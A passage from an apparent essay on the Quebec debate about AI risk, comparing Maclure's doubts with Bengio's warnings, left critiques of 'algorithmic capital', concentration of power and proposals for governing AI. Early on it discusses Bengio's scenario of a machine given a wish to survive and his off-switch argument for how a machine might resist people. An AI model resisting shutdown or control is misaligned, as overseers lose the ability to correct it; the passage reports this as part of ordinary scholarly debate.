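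Maclure's argument is strongest against the idea of a machine with a mind like ours, but Bengio's warning requires only a system competent in enough areas to be dangerous. Maclure did not show that hacking, planning or persuasion requires living cells. He acknowledged that his position needed a fuller argument than he could give there, and that all these theories remained speculative. His doubt about timing, unlike his doubt about inorganic matter, was based on the systems of the day.

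Bengio's simplest scenario also has a gap. If a human has to give a machine the wish to survive, the scenario begins as misuse and doesn't explain how a machine would come to resist people on its own. He needed the off-switch argument he had given the senators in July to explain that.

That same August, in his essay on the psychology of AI researchers, Bengio asked how rational colleagues with shared humanist values could disagree so strongly, and looked for part of the answer in their feelings. The conclusion to the volume by Bengio and colleagues attributes the disagreement partly to different ideas of what AI can do and what human intelligence is. The second explanation seems to fit Maclure better, because he gave reasons drawn from a theory of the mind. Showing that someone has a motive for optimism would not refute those reasons.

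### Capital and power

Another group of Quebec critics had been writing about AI before Bengio's warnings and started from the question of ownership. Jonathan Durand Folco (2022), of Saint Paul University in Ottawa, wrote about "algorithmic capital" in *Bienvenue au royaume du capital algorithmique*, which the magazine Relations published in autumn 2022, several months before the pause letter. According to an author note for Martin, Mussi and colleagues, Écosociété published two books by these critics in 2023. Durand Folco wrote *Le capital algorithmique* with Jonathan Martineau, who teaches at Concordia University in Montreal. Eric Martin and Sébastien Mussi, both college philosophy teachers, wrote *Bienvenue dans la machine*.

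In a book of twenty theses, Durand Folco and Martineau argue that nobody can understand the rise of algorithms without understanding how capitalism has changed over the past twenty years. Berthier interviewed them about the book for a Belgian magazine in *Des logiques algorithmiques au service du capital et contre la démocratie*. They made the argument in English in *The AI fix?* in November 2023, and in spring 2024 they published *Vers une théorie globale du capitalisme algorithmique* in a special issue of a Quebec socialist journal.

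In Nouveaux Cahiers du socialisme's *L'intelligence artificielle* (2024), the editors gave the example of Bell Canada, which introduced voice recognition on its telephone lines in 1995 and eliminated a few thousand jobs, most of them held by women. The system worked as the company intended, so neither misuse in the usual sense nor loss of control describes the harm. If ownership is the root of the problem, a six-month pause would not address it, because the same companies would still own the systems afterward. Durand Folco's contribution to the issue looks to the commons, resources that communities manage together, and to a communism of degrowth and sparing use of technology. Martin wrote about "technocapitalist acceleration".

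These critics had opponents on their own side. Ouellet (2024), who also wrote for the socialist journal's special issue, published a critical study of *Le capital algorithmique* in the journal *Philosophiques*. Its title, *Misère de la théorie critique des algorithmes* (roughly "The poverty of the critical theory of algorithms"), echoes Marx's attack on Proudhon.

None of the four took part in the August panel, but its participants discussed the concentration of power at length. Solomun objected that a handful of companies were making decisions that affect billions of people. Bengio doubted that the market would correct this. He wrote that companies try to dominate their markets as far as they can, and that money brings power. Competition might offset that, but advanced AI needs enormous computing budgets and rare talent, which only a few companies can afford. In his worst case, a person,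 company or government with a large lead in AI would gain economic dominance, then political and finally military control.

Bengio had changed his list of dangers since July. The second danger he gave the senators was unintended harm from AI used as a tool, while the second in the panel document is the excessive concentration of power. His diagnosis is now fairly close to that of Durand Folco and Martineau, but his remedy is milder. He wanted organisations with a public mission to audit the companies' systems and build alternatives to them, under democratic control, but he did not propose to replace private ownership. He left open whether public laboratories could keep up with companies that spend so much more.

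### Who should govern AI?

Every contributor to the panel document accepted that AI needs international governance. Hugo Loiseau, a political scientist at the Université de Sherbrooke, recommended the nuclear non-proliferation system as a model, much as Bengio had before the Senate. Yet in another answer he explained why states might refuse such governance. When one state gains an advantage from a new technology, others copy it, and the strongest want to restrict everyone else without accepting limits themselves. He thought efforts to stop the spread of cyberweapons were hardly working. Because people can copy software, AI is more like a cyberweapon than a warhead in this respect, which is a serious problem for the model he recommended.

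Lequesne also considered international law weak and national efforts too small. She put more hope in regional rules like the EU's, because companies that want to sell in a large market may adopt its standards elsewhere. Maclure warned against using the need for a treaty as an excuse to wait. He wanted states to regulate AI at every level and to tax large internet companies to support the media and artists whose income they had damaged. Powell wanted to hold engineers responsible for their systems, with certification that they would have to renew. She contrasted this with the usual practice of blaming the operator, as happened after a self-driving Uber car killed a woman in Arizona in 2018.

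Lequesne also thought that officials and companies had kept citizens out of the debate by calling it too technical or by appealing to economic and security needs. She wanted a permanent public forum alongside the laboratories, and cited sociological research on nuclear power in which scientists and citizens had complemented each other. Beauchemin had asked for something similar after his visit with Mila's researchers. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy also wanted citizens involved at every stage, thinking the issues too important to leave to AI experts or politicians alone.
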